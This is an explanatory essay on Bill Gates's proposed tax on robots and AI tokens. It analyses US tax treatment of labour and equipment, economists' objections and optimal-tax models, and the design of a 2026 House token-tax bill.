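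The subsidy moves the cost to taxpayers, and it more than doubles if the government also raises pay to $25 an hour to attract enough aides. Reserving ten hours a week for an aide and leaving the rest to the robot costs less in total than reserving all the care at today's wage, even though the aide earns almost 50% more per hour. But each family then needs only a third as many hours from an aide, so the rule would protect the same number of jobs only if three times as many families received care.

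## Does the tax system favour machines over workers?

Reserving jobs would protect only some workers. For the rest, Gates wants to use taxes to make machines less attractive to employers, because he thinks the current system favours machines over people. He writes that an employer who hires someone pays payroll tax on the wages, but one who buys a robot "can usually write it off right away as a business expense". He concludes that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

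Both halves of the comparison are accurate. Put together, they can give the impression that employers cannot write off wages, which they can.

### Payroll tax and write-offs

Payroll tax pays for Social Security, the US public pension, and part of Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. The employer pays 7.65% on top of the wage and the worker pays another 7.65% out of it, or 15.3% in total. Most of this goes to Social Security, and that part applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's pay in 2026. Employers also pay smaller taxes for unemployment insurance. None of these taxes apply to work done by a robot.

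Writing off a cost means subtracting it from taxable profit. American corporations pay 21% federal tax on their profits, so an extra $1,000 of costs cuts a profitable company's tax bill by $210, whether it spends the money on wages, AI tokens or a robot. Companies deduct wages and tokens in the year they pay for them, but traditionally had to spread the deduction for a machine over several years. Expensing lets them deduct the machine's whole price at once.

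Congress allowed full expensing of most equipment from 2018 and then began to phase it out. In early 2025 companies could expense only 40% of the price, and by 2027 they would have had to deduct the whole price over several years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). A July 2025 law made full expensing permanent. It covers equipment acquired after January 19 of that year, according to Barchart's *6 Major Ways the OBBB Affects Your Business Taxes*. Congress adopted expensing deliberately to encourage investment, although *Bill Gates wants to tax robots* (Pringle, 2026) calls the favourable treatment of robots a loophole.

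Expensing lets a company save tax sooner, but the benefit is small. A company that buys a $60,000 robot saves $12,600 in tax whether it deducts the full price immediately or over several years. If it had to claim the deduction in five equal yearly parts, starting now, the savings would be worth about $11,460 today at 5% interest. Expensing therefore gains the company about $1,140, or about 2% of the robot's price.

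Adam Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that expensing gives machines the same treatment that wages already get, and is not a subsidy. Michel works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new taxes, but he is right on this point. Etzioni, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, supports a robot tax, arguing that an employer owes payroll tax for as long as a worker stays, whereas a robot "gets written off in year one". But the employer also writes off the worker's wages every year, so the main remaining difference for the employer is payroll tax.

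### Effective tax rates

The rest of the gap comes from taxes paid after the money leaves the company. The worker pays payroll tax and income tax on the whole wage, while the investors who financed the robot may pay very little tax on their return. Economists compare the two tax burdens by calculating effective tax rates.

The effective tax rate on labour is the share of what an employer pays that the worker doesn't keep. A worker on $20 an hour costs the employer $21.53, including $1.53 in payroll tax. The worker pays another $1.53 in payroll tax and, at a typical rate of 10%, $2 in income tax, and keeps $16.47. The total tax is $5.06, or 23.5% of what the employer pays.

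In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5%. They use the same payroll and income tax rates, but also allow for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at about 65 cents for each dollar the employer spends. Their estimate rises to 33.5% if they include the public support that people lose when they take a job. For equipment and software, they estimate an effective rate of about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs account for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

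The 2025 law lowered the rates again. The Congressional Research Service estimated them for corporate investments with a typical mix of borrowing and shareholders' money:

| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

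The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress, puts the tax rate on new equipment at around 6%, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Both estimates are far below the rate on labour.

Companies pay 21% tax on their profits, but equipment faces almost no tax because they can deduct its full cost immediately. Suppose a $100 machine brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. Deducting the $100 at once saves the company $21 in tax, so it has spent only $79. A year later it pays 21% of the $110 and keeps $86.90. That is 10% more than it spent, the same return as if there were no tax. If it had to wait a year to deduct the $100, it would spend $100 and keep $107.90, so tax would take 21% of its $10 return.

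The rate can even be negative. A company that borrows to buy equipment can also deduct the interest, and the lender, such as a pension fund, often pays little tax on it. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate on equipment bought entirely with debt at −21.2%, which amounts to a subsidy. Research gets the largest subsidy because it qualifies for a tax credit as well as expensing. If Gates is worried that the tax system speeds up automation, tax breaks for companies developing AI may matter as much as those for companies buying robots.

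Michel disputes the comparison between labour and capital. He cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take 17% of labour income on average, and the economist Kyle Pomerleau's finding that average tax rates on investment are generally between the mid-20s and mid-30s. Corporations pay a 21% tax on their profits, and shareholders then pay up to 23.8% on dividends and on gains from selling their shares.

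These figures measure different things. The very low rates apply to an investment that earns just enough to be worth making. Expensing does not remove the tax on profits above that level, so a company with an exceptionally profitable AI product still pays a lot of tax. But a hotel deciding whether one more robot is worthwhile faces the low rate, and Gates is talking about this decision.

Michel also argues that the employer's half of payroll tax falls mainly on workers, because employers offer lower wages to make up for it. If so, abolishing it would eventually raise wages and leave the cost of hiring much the same. But taxes on wages can still lead an employer to choose a robot over a worker. The worker in the example takes home $16.47 an hour. Without any tax on wages, an employer could hire the worker for that amount, which is less than the $18 a robot would cost. With the tax, the worker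 costs $21.53, so the robot is cheaper.

### The $20 worker and the $10 robot

In Gates's own example, the worker costs $21.53 an hour and the robot costs $10. Abolishing the employer's payroll tax would reduce the worker's cost to $20, still twice the robot's. Even if the worker paid no payroll or income tax and accepted $16.47 an hour, the robot would be much cheaper. The write-off doesn't affect the comparison because it reduces both costs by the same proportion.

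To make the robot as expensive as the worker, a government would have to tax it at about 115%. A smaller tax would save the job only if the robot was already nearly as expensive as the worker:

| Tax on the robot | Robot's hourly cost before tax, if the tax is to save the job |
|---|---|
| 5% | $20.50 to $21.53 |
| 10% | $19.57 to $21.53 |
| 25% | $17.22 to $21.53 |
| 50% | $14.35 to $21.53 |
| 115% | About $10 to $21.53 |

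In this example, either abolishing the employer's payroll tax or taxing robots at 7.65% would stop robots costing between $20 and $21.53 from replacing the worker.

For many tasks across the economy, machines and workers may cost about the same. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that adding an automation tax of 10.15% to the tax system of the 2010s would have raised employment by 1.14%, or about 1.8 million jobs in a country with 160 million. In their model, the tax stops companies from automating a task only when doing so would cut its cost by less than 10.15%. The estimate predates today's AI, and if machines quickly become much cheaper than people, the tax would affect fewer tasks.

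Falling prices also mean the tax would often delay automation instead of preventing it. If the robot's cost falls by 10% a year, a 10% tax postpones the day it becomes cheaper than the worker by about 11 months, and a 115% tax by a little over seven years. Gates claims only that a tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little", which is fair for a modest rate. Since he thinks people need time to prepare, even a short delay has some value to him.

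Etzioni wants Congress to tax labour and capital equally. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, has called for changes to write-offs with a similar aim, and Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner have proposed ending full expensing for data centres, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Such changes would barely raise the robot's cost in Gates's example, because the effective rate applies only to the investors' return, not to the machine's whole cost. Suppose the return makes up $1 of the robot's $10 hourly cost, and the rest covers wear, power and repairs. Raising the effective rate from 3.3% to labour's 25.5% would add about 30 cents an hour. Restoring the rate from before the 2025 law would add about eight cents.

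For the same reason, the 25.5% and 3.3% rates make the bias look larger than it is for an employer choosing between a person and a machine. The tax system favours the machine, as Gates says, but in his example almost all the robot's advantage comes from its price.

### Paying for the safety net

Gates also wants the tax because he expects governments to need the money. Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax* reprints a passage in which he writes that revenue will fall as people work less, "just when the demand for those services is greatest". "Those services" are retraining and other public support.

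The US government depends heavily on taxing wages. It raised $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, including $2.7 trillion from individual income tax and $1.7 trillion from payroll tax, according to the CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Those two taxes supplied 84% of the total, and corporate income tax supplied 9%. Labour's share is lower than 84% because people also pay income tax on investments and business profits. View from the Peak's *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition* puts the income tax that employers and others withheld at $1.95 trillion. Adding payroll tax gives about $3.7 trillion, or roughly 70% of federal revenue.

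Gates's example shows how replacing a worker with a robot can reduce tax revenue. The government collects $5.06 in payroll and income tax for each hour the person works. If the company switches to the robot and keeps the $11.53 it saves as profit, it pays an extra $2.42 in corporate tax. The government is $2.64 an hour worse off, before paying any unemployment benefit. The loss is smaller if the shareholders and the robot's maker pay more tax, or if the worker finds another job. If competition forces the company to pass on its savings in lower prices, the extra corporate tax disappears, though customers may spend more elsewhere.

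Total revenue may still rise if AI makes the economy grow faster. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its present share of income. Iselin told Axios that the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table" without major changes in how it taxes capital (*Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

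Dynan and colleagues examine a scenario closer to the one Gates fears. Over 30 years, AI gradually raises the unemployment rate by two percentage points and reduces the share of adults in the labour force by four percentage points. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Even so, the economy is 35% larger at the end than it would have been without these gains from AI, and federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP. If workers in the richest fifth shared in the gains, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP, because the government taxes wages more heavily than income from capital.

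Those results count against Gates's prediction that revenue will fall, at least in the long run. They give less reason to think that governments could afford what he wants. The scenario assumes no new programmes for displaced workers, and the job losses might come before most of the growth. Much of the fall in debt also comes from assuming that public spending grows more slowly than the economy. The government would have more money, but it would collect a smaller share of the gains than if those gains went to workers. *The Future of Tax Policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) concludes that the main tax burden will have to move away from labour.

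The technology think tank ITIF sees no need for such a change. It argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell sharply for many years, which it considers very unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. CBO forecasts that wages and salaries will stay at about 42% of GDP until 2036, which gives this view some support. But CBO assumes that AI will have only a small effect on productivity growth, so its forecast does not show what would happen if Gates were right about the technology.

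A tax on AI cannot fully achieve both of Gates's aims, slowing AI down and raising money. Tracy Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax which sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. In Gates's example, a 10% tax on the robot raises $1 an hour but saves no job, while a tax just above 115% saves the job but raises nothing. A tax of about a third would replace the $2.64 an hour the government lost, allowing for the company's lower profits, but would leave nothing for retraining. Gordon and Patel prefer strengthening taxes on capital income in general.

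### Who should get the money, and what should be exempt

Gates wants the money to reach people who lose their jobs to AI and robots, people whose hours or wages fall, and communities where the losses are concentrated. He thinks governments should start building the systems now so they are ready when the need becomes acute.

Deciding who qualifies would be hard. Dynan and colleagues expect it to be even harder to show that AI caused a particular job loss than to show that foreign trade did. The US used to run a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It offered training and, for workers aged 50 and over, wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $20 an hour to $16 would have received $2 an hour. Studies that Dynan and colleagues cite found that wage insurance helped people return to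 work. The programme's authorisation has lapsed, and it does not cover anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

Gates's list also leaves out young people whom employers never hired, the group for whom there is the best evidence of harm so far. They have not lost a job or had their hours or wages fall. Retraining might help them, but US training programmes have a mixed record. Programmes that prepare people for occupations with strong local demand have done better, and a government could open them to new graduates as well as displaced workers.

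Gates says the tax should not slow down "purely beneficial uses of AI, like making medicine and education cheaper". A government could easily exempt a system that spots strokes on scans and replaces nobody. But staff account for much of the cost of hospitals and schools, so AI will often make their services cheaper by letting them employ fewer people. If a hospital uses AI to answer its phones and dismisses 20 receptionists, patients may pay less, but the receptionists will need the support the tax is meant to fund. Gates does not say whether the hospital should pay the tax.

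## Where did the robot tax come from, and is it bad economics?

Gates first called for a robot tax in February 2017, in an interview with Kevin Delaney, then editor of the business news site Quartz. He said that when a factory worker does $50,000 worth of work, the government collects income and social security taxes. If a robot does the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level".

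According to the transcript in Delaney's *Bill Gates: This is why we should tax robots*, Gates wanted a robot tax to slow automation "somewhat", so that governments could find out which communities automation hurt most and which retraining programmes worked. He also wanted the tax to raise money to move displaced workers into care and teaching, where he saw an "immense shortage" of people. He said governments would have to direct this because businesses would not do it for people on low incomes.

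Gates named no rate, but "a similar level" implies a high one. Payroll tax on a $50,000 wage comes to $7,650, and income tax at a typical 10% adds $5,000. If a robot cost $25,000 a year, the government would have to tax it at about 51% to collect the same $12,650.

### Europe and South Korea

On February 16, 2017, the day before Quartz published the interview, the European Parliament rejected a proposal to tax robot owners and spend the money on training workers who lost their jobs, but passed the rest of the resolution, which concerned legal rules for robots. According to Powers, in *Would Bill Gates's proposed robot tax help workers?*, the French Socialist presidential candidate Benoît Hamon wanted a robot tax to help fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Hamon won about 6% of the vote that April.

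South Korea went furthest, announcing in August 2017 that it would cut a tax credit for automation equipment by up to two percentage points. The credit let companies subtract between 3% and 7% of what they spent on the equipment from their tax bills. Newspapers called the cut the world's first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy. For a company buying $1 million of equipment, a cut from 7% to 5% costs $20,000, much the same as a 2% tax on the price.

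### What changed by 2026

Gates told GeekWire in August 2026 that he still supported the tax, but his argument for it has changed. In 2017 he thought displaced workers could fill the gaps in care and teaching, and that society would be better off if they did. He now expects AI to remove more jobs than it creates, so he wants the money for a safety net as well as for retraining. He has also added AI tokens to the tax, which extends it to office software.

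He has also become less wary of bans. In 2017 he called taxation "a better way to handle it than just banning some elements of it". His Human Reserved proposal would keep machines out of some work, and the tax would apply to the rest.

The public may be more receptive to a robot tax now. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, cites an August 2026 Pew survey in which 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs. By 2019, ITIF was already complaining in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* of a "veritable tidal wave" of calls for a robot tax since Gates's interview.

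### Summers's objections

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote the best-known reply, *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, in March 2017. He said he usually agreed with Gates and shared his concern about lost jobs, but he called the tax "profoundly misguided".

Summers saw no reason to single out robots. Airport kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also replace workers, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. In April he was still asking "why robots?" in an interview with Marketplace, *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense* (2017). He doubted that experts could distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive, or that the tax authorities could apply the distinction.

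He is right about the distinction. Tax officials could easily list industrial robots, since they already sort equipment into types to decide how quickly companies may write it off. But the same robot arm might replace a welder in one factory and let another factory take on orders it would otherwise have refused. *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* (2018) treats a robot tax as equivalent to a higher corporate tax because robots are so hard to define. Gates himself raised the problem in the Quartz interview, when he mentioned restaurants where customers order from a screen and asked, "what do you call that?" Taxing tokens as well means he no longer singles out robots, but it does not help officials decide which tokens replaced a worker.

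Summers also argued that new technology often makes products better as well as cheaper. He expected driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, and robots already helped surgeons operate more precisely. Inventors keep only a small part of the benefit because competitors copy them, so he saw as much reason to subsidise such machines as to tax them. This is a good argument for subsidising research, which the US tax system does generously, but a weaker one for subsidising the hundredth hotel that buys the same cleaning robot, because that hotel invents nothing. However, taxing hotels that buy robots also shrinks the inventor's market.

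Summers thought the most fundamental problem with a robot tax was that it makes the economy smaller. He imagined 50 people building robots that could do the work of 100. A high enough tax would prevent this, but without it society could have the extra output and use other taxes to support the displaced workers. Economists make the same case for free trade, so he called the robot tax "protectionism against progress".

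Any extra output depends on what the displaced workers do next. In an economy of 150 people who each produce one unit a day, 50 might switch to building Summers's robots, which produce 100 units. If the other 100 people keep working, output rises from 150 to 200. If the robots replace them and none finds other work, output falls to 100. Output grows only if more than half of them find other work. Companies might buy the robots either way, because they consider the wages they save and not what happens to the workers afterwards.

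Summers was writing when most displaced workers could expect to find other work, while Gates is writing about a future in which many cannot. Another weakness of the comparison with trade is that governments often fail to compensate the people who lose out. The US programme for workers displaced by trade, for example, has lapsed.

Summers also warned that taxing robots may drive production abroad. This applies to factories, but not to work that must be done on site, such as cleaning hotel rooms in Chicago. Instead of the tax, he suggested better education and retraining, wage subsidies for groups with severe employment problems, investment in infrastructure and possibly public jobs. He did not say how to pay for these measures, and Gates's tax is partly a way to do that.

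### Do robots reduce employment?

Other economists thought a robot tax would hurt the people it was supposed to help. In *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed*, Seamans (2017) argued that it would discourage investment and slow economic growth. He argued that it would also reduce hiring and wage growth where robots help workers instead of replacing them. He said this was his view "based on the data we currently have".

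In 2020, however, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of adults in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Seamans could still be right about particular companies, since one that installs robots may grow by taking business from its rivals.

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, made the most detailed case that automation creates jobs, in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs* (Bessen and Cianciolo, 2017). He agreed with Gates about retraining but said a tax would slow job growth. Besides bank tellers, he pointed to cashiers and paralegals. The number of cashiers rose after shops adopted barcode scanners. Software that searches legal documents became a billion-dollar business after 2000, yet jobs in legal support grew by 1.1% a year until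 2013.

His main historical example is cloth. Between 1810 and 1910, machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of American textile workers grew because cloth became so cheap that each person bought ten times as much. By the 1950s people had all the clothes they wanted, so further price cuts no longer raised sales much, and automation began to destroy jobs. The cotton industry shrank from 400,000 workers to 16,000.

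A tenfold rise in demand per person would not have been enough to save those jobs. If each person buys ten times as much cloth and each yard takes one-fiftieth of the labour, the industry needs only a fifth as many workers per head of population. But the US population grew almost thirteenfold over the century, which would have raised total employment in the industry to about two and a half times its starting level, ignoring trade. The population now grows by less than 1% a year, so to save jobs today, each customer would have to buy far more of whatever AI makes cheaper.

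Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, objected more bluntly that Gates "wants to put a tax on productivity growth" (Baker 2017). Summers called it a paradox that machines seemed to be destroying jobs so fast when productivity, or output per hour, was hardly rising at the time. One explanation was that machines were not yet replacing people on the scale Gates feared.

### Production efficiency

Most of these objections rest on a theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. It concerns production efficiency, which means that no rearrangement of inputs could yield more output.

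Suppose a hotel pays $10 to have a person clean a room and $9 to have a robot do it. A 20% tax on the robot raises its cost to $10.80, so the hotel keeps the cleaner. Cleaning the room then uses $10 worth of resources instead of $9, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxed hotel stays instead, the hotel would use the robot, the government would collect revenue, and the $1 saved per room could be used to compensate the cleaner.

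Diamond and Mirrlees showed that this reasoning holds even when every available tax does some damage. A tax on hotel stays discourages travel, and a tax on wages discourages work. A tax on robots discourages both, because it raises prices and lowers incomes, and it also makes production wasteful. Their theorem covers anything companies use to produce something else, including robots and most AI tokens.

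It also requires that the government be able to tax each product and each type of labour at its own rate, and to tax away profits beyond a normal return on investment. No government can do all of this. For example, two people with the same income generally pay the same income tax, whatever their occupation.

### When a robot tax makes sense

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro explain how that limit can justify a robot tax. They divide people into routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. They use "robots" to mean any technology that has both effects, including software.

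Say a routine worker earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $40. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only their incomes, so it offers a top-up to everyone who earns $800 a week. The routine worker qualifies by working 40 hours. The engineer can qualify by cutting back to 20 hours, and some will if the top-up is generous. The government therefore has to keep the top-up small.

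If a robot tax moves the two wages to $22 and $38, the routine worker earns $880 a week, and the engineer has to work 23 hours to earn the same. Cutting back is then less attractive to the engineer, so the government can pay a larger top-up. The best robot tax balances this gain against the output lost by using fewer robots.

The argument depends on robots affecting the two wages differently. The economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that if one kind of worker can simply substitute for another, a tax on inputs cannot change their relative wages. In that case, the government should again avoid distorting production.

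### How high should the tax be?

To put a number on it, Rebelo and colleagues built a model of the US economy that matches the occupations and wage gaps of 1988 to 2017. People choose routine or non-routine work before starting their careers and cannot change later, while robots become steadily cheaper. In a 2020 revision of the paper, the researchers calculated the best robot tax for each decade:

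| Start of the plan | Fall in robot prices | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Slow, as in the past | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2018 | Fast, like computer prices | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 1988 | Slow, as in the past | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

If robot prices fall slowly, the tax drops to zero after the third decade. By then, everyone who chose routine work before the plan began has retired. Younger people can still choose, and policy in the model helps them by encouraging them to learn non-routine skills. Protecting routine wages would weaken that encouragement. As robots get cheaper, the economy also loses more output when the tax discourages their use.

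This is close to Gates's reasoning about the 55-year-old construction worker who cannot start again. It supports a small tax for as long as such workers need it, but not a permanent one.

A government might find it hard to let the tax expire. Under a plan that began in 1988, the tax would have reached zero by 2018, yet when the same model is started afresh in 2018, the best rate is 5.1%. By then there is a new group of routine workers who can no longer change occupation, and the government would be tempted to help them too. If young people expect this help every time, fewer of them will learn other skills.

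Two other studies reached similar results by different methods. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive formulas for the best tax from evidence on how robots have changed wages at different income levels, without building a detailed model of the economy. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, this gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value and at most 0.11% on trade. Werning said they had "all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax" and were surprised by how small it was.

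Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even though inequality is rising. The size of the tax depends on how much one more robot would widen the wage gap, not on how wide the gap already is.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* adds a third group of workers, those in manual jobs that robots cannot easily do, and lets pay vary within each occupation. He finds that a robot tax brings the US small gains, which become negligible as robots get cheaper. Rebelo and colleagues describe his results as broadly consistent with theirs.

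These rates are all far below the 51% that Gates's 2017 argument implied, and much too low to stop the $10-an-hour robot from replacing the $20-an-hour worker. South Korea's cut of up to two percentage points was about the size of the optimal tax in the models.

The models do not test all of Gates's case. Rebelo and colleagues say their reason for taxing robots differs from his, because automation in their model increases total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) notes that most research in this area assumes governments have enough revenue for essential services.

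### If AI can do every kind of work

Rebelo and colleagues also assume that non-routine work will always be available to young people. In the long run of their model, everyone does non-routine work and machines do the rest. Gates doubts that this work will remain available, because he expects AI to take over mental work as well.

If he is right, there would be no reason to end the tax, since retirement would no longer remove the workers who need help. But the case for having the tax would also weaken, because in these models it helps by narrowing the gap between two groups of workers. If AI lowered the wages of cleaners and engineers alike, the important gap would be between people who live on wages and people who own AI, and taxes on profits or wealth would address that more directly.

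Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect the main tax burden to move away from labour, and they divide this future into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still buy most of what the economy produces, so the two economists would rely mainly on taxing consumption. In the second, AI systems operate autonomously and use a growing share of resources themselves, for example to build more computers. Human consumption then becomes too small a tax base, and governments have to tax the AI systems' capital. Taxing that capital heavily raises more revenue immediately but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later.

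A value added tax (VAT), the consumption tax that most rich countries outside the US use, shows how the first stage could work. A hotel charges its guests VAT and gets back the VAT it paid on its robots. A 10% VAT on a $100 room raises $10 whether a person or a robot cleaned it, so the tax gives the hotel no reason to choose the more expensive method. A VAT would therefore replace some lost wage tax revenue without violating production efficiency. But it would not serve Gates's other aim of slowing automation, and without compensation it would take a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones.

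### The value of work

Gates does not dispute that his tax is inefficient in the usual sense. He replies in the essay that his critics are "not considering the broader value of work for individuals and society", and that faster innovation will let society "afford a little inefficiency".

The first half of this reply is consistent with economic theory. If a job benefits the worker's family and neighbours in ways that nobody pays for, an employer will ignore those benefits when deciding whether to automate. Too many jobs will then disappear, and a tax that corrects this makes the economy more efficient.

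If the builder could earn $16 an hour in a care home while a $10-an-hour robot did the building work, keeping the builder on the site would mean giving up $16 worth of care to save $10 on the robot. That is a loss of $6 an hour, or about $12,000 a year, which is justified only if the old job is worth at least that much more than the new one in ways that wages don't capture.

As evidence of the wider harm, Gates mentions research linking factory closures to deaths from opioid overdoses. He probably means *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019), which covers 112 US counties that relied heavily on manufacturing and lay within commuting distance of a car assembly plant. In 29 counties a nearby plant closed between 2002 and 2009, and in the other 83 the plants stayed open until at least 2016.

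Before the closures, both groups had about one opioid overdose death a year per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65. Deaths then rose nationwide, including in both groups, so the researchers measured how much more they rose where a plant had closed. Five years after a closure, the difference was 8.6 deaths per 100,000, about 85% above the rate they would otherwise have expected. The plausible range is wide, from 2.6 to 14.6. The increase was largest among white men under 35, at 20.1 additional deaths per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among older white men.

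Several checks support the result. Deaths had followed similar trends in the two groups before the closures, and people did not move away in unusual numbers afterwards. In counties with less manufacturing, a nearby closure had a much smaller effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. But they could not rule out another local change at the same time, such as a new supply of heroin. The counties also held only 2.7% of American working-age adults.

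Other research generally supports this. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* cites a study in which a 1% rise in a county's unemployment rate was associated with a 4.6% rise in its overdose death rate.

A rough calculation suggests that harm on this scale could justify the inefficiency of Gates's proposal. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 8.6 deaths a year would be valued at about $112 million. If a closure removed 5,000 jobs for every 100,000 adults, including jobs at suppliers and local shops, the loss would be about $22,000 a year for each job. At the lower end of the researchers' range, it would be about $7,000. The $12,000 needed to justify keeping the builder's job lies between these two estimates.

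But those deaths followed the sudden loss of a region's main employer. A hotel in a busy city that replaces one cleaner would not cause comparable harm, yet it would pay the same robot tax as the last factory in a small town. AI has so far reduced the hiring of young people more than it has caused layoffs, and the study doesn't cover a case of reduced hiring. Its findings on deaths among men under 35 may still be relevant, because some of those men could have been hoping for a job at the plant. The researchers could not check, because death certificates don't record where people worked.

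The study also cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing pay. If the loss of pay caused the deaths, generous benefits might have prevented many of them without keeping any plant open. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, published in 2022. They gave some refugees a simple paid job and others the same amount of money without work. The job improved mental wellbeing much more than the money did, and two thirds of those with a job were willing to go on working for a time without pay. Refugees who are not allowed to work may value a job more than most people do, but the result supports Gates's claim that work has value beyond its pay.

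A robot tax may not be the best way to provide work. It protects a job only if a machine is about to take it. A wage subsidy, one of Summers's suggestions, would encourage employers to hire people for any kind of work, including young people whom companies no longer recruit. But the subsidy would need funding, while the tax raises some money.

### Can a richer society afford it?

The second half of Gates's reply is reasonable if the tax is low. A 5% tax saves a job only if a robot would cut the employer's costs by less than 5%, so for the $20 worker it wastes at most about $1 an hour. A tax high enough to stop the employer from replacing that worker with the $10 robot could waste $10 an hour, which is more than "a little".

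If AI makes the economy much larger, most of that gain would remain even if a robot tax caused substantial waste. In the scenario that Dynan and colleagues examined, AI leaves the economy 35% larger after 30 years. If a robot tax wasted 1% of each year's output, the economy would still be about 34% larger.

The tax could slow growth itself, as Seamans feared. If it reduced growth from 3% a year to 2.9%, the economy would be about 3% smaller after 30 years than without it, and the gap would keep widening. Gates is relying on rapid innovation to make up for the inefficiency, so the cost depends on whether the tax only delays the use of existing machines or also discourages companies from developing better ones.

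## How would a tax on AI tokens work?

In his passage on the tax, which Going Concern reprints, Gates doesn't give a rate or say exactly what a government would tax or who would pay. He asks only that the tax be "targeted" so that it spares beneficial uses of AI.

Three Democrats in the US House had already made most of these choices in a token tax bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044; U.S. Congress, 2026). Greg Casar of Texas, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California introduced it on August 6, 2026, almost three weeks before the essay appeared.

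### By the token or by the dollar

A government could charge a fixed amount per token, as it does per gallon of petrol, or a percentage of the price, as with a sales tax. A fixed charge requires an agreed definition of a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, asks "How do you actually identify one token" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

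AI companies split text into tokens in different ways. If a company changed its software to split a contract into 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000, it would halve its tax on that contract without doing any less work. Some languages also need more tokens for the same sentence, so their speakers would pay more.

A tax set as a percentage of the price largely avoids both problems. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose one in *Position*. If tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays the government 10 cents.

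A percentage tax is also easier to check. A company that owed a fixed charge per token could underreport its usage, and outsiders can't see how many tokens a model used in hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model keep its own count. If that failed, the government would apply a standard charge for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The researchers concede that nobody has yet made the first two methods work. With a percentage tax, inspectors could start from invoices. Business customers deduct their AI bills from taxable profit, so they have good reason to record the full amount.

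But a lot of AI has no separate price. Companies give chatbots away, build AI into office software, and run their own models for their own staff.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The bill deals with this by charging a company whichever is larger, 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the same rates. In an interview reprinted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar says the revenue calculation stops companies "gaming the system" by redefining a token.

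For most companies, the "token tax" would probably be a tax on AI revenue, because the revenue calculation has the higher rate. A company that earns $10 billion from AI would owe $300 million on that revenue. It would owe more under the token calculation only if its tokens were worth over $15 billion, which could happen if it gave a lot of AI away.

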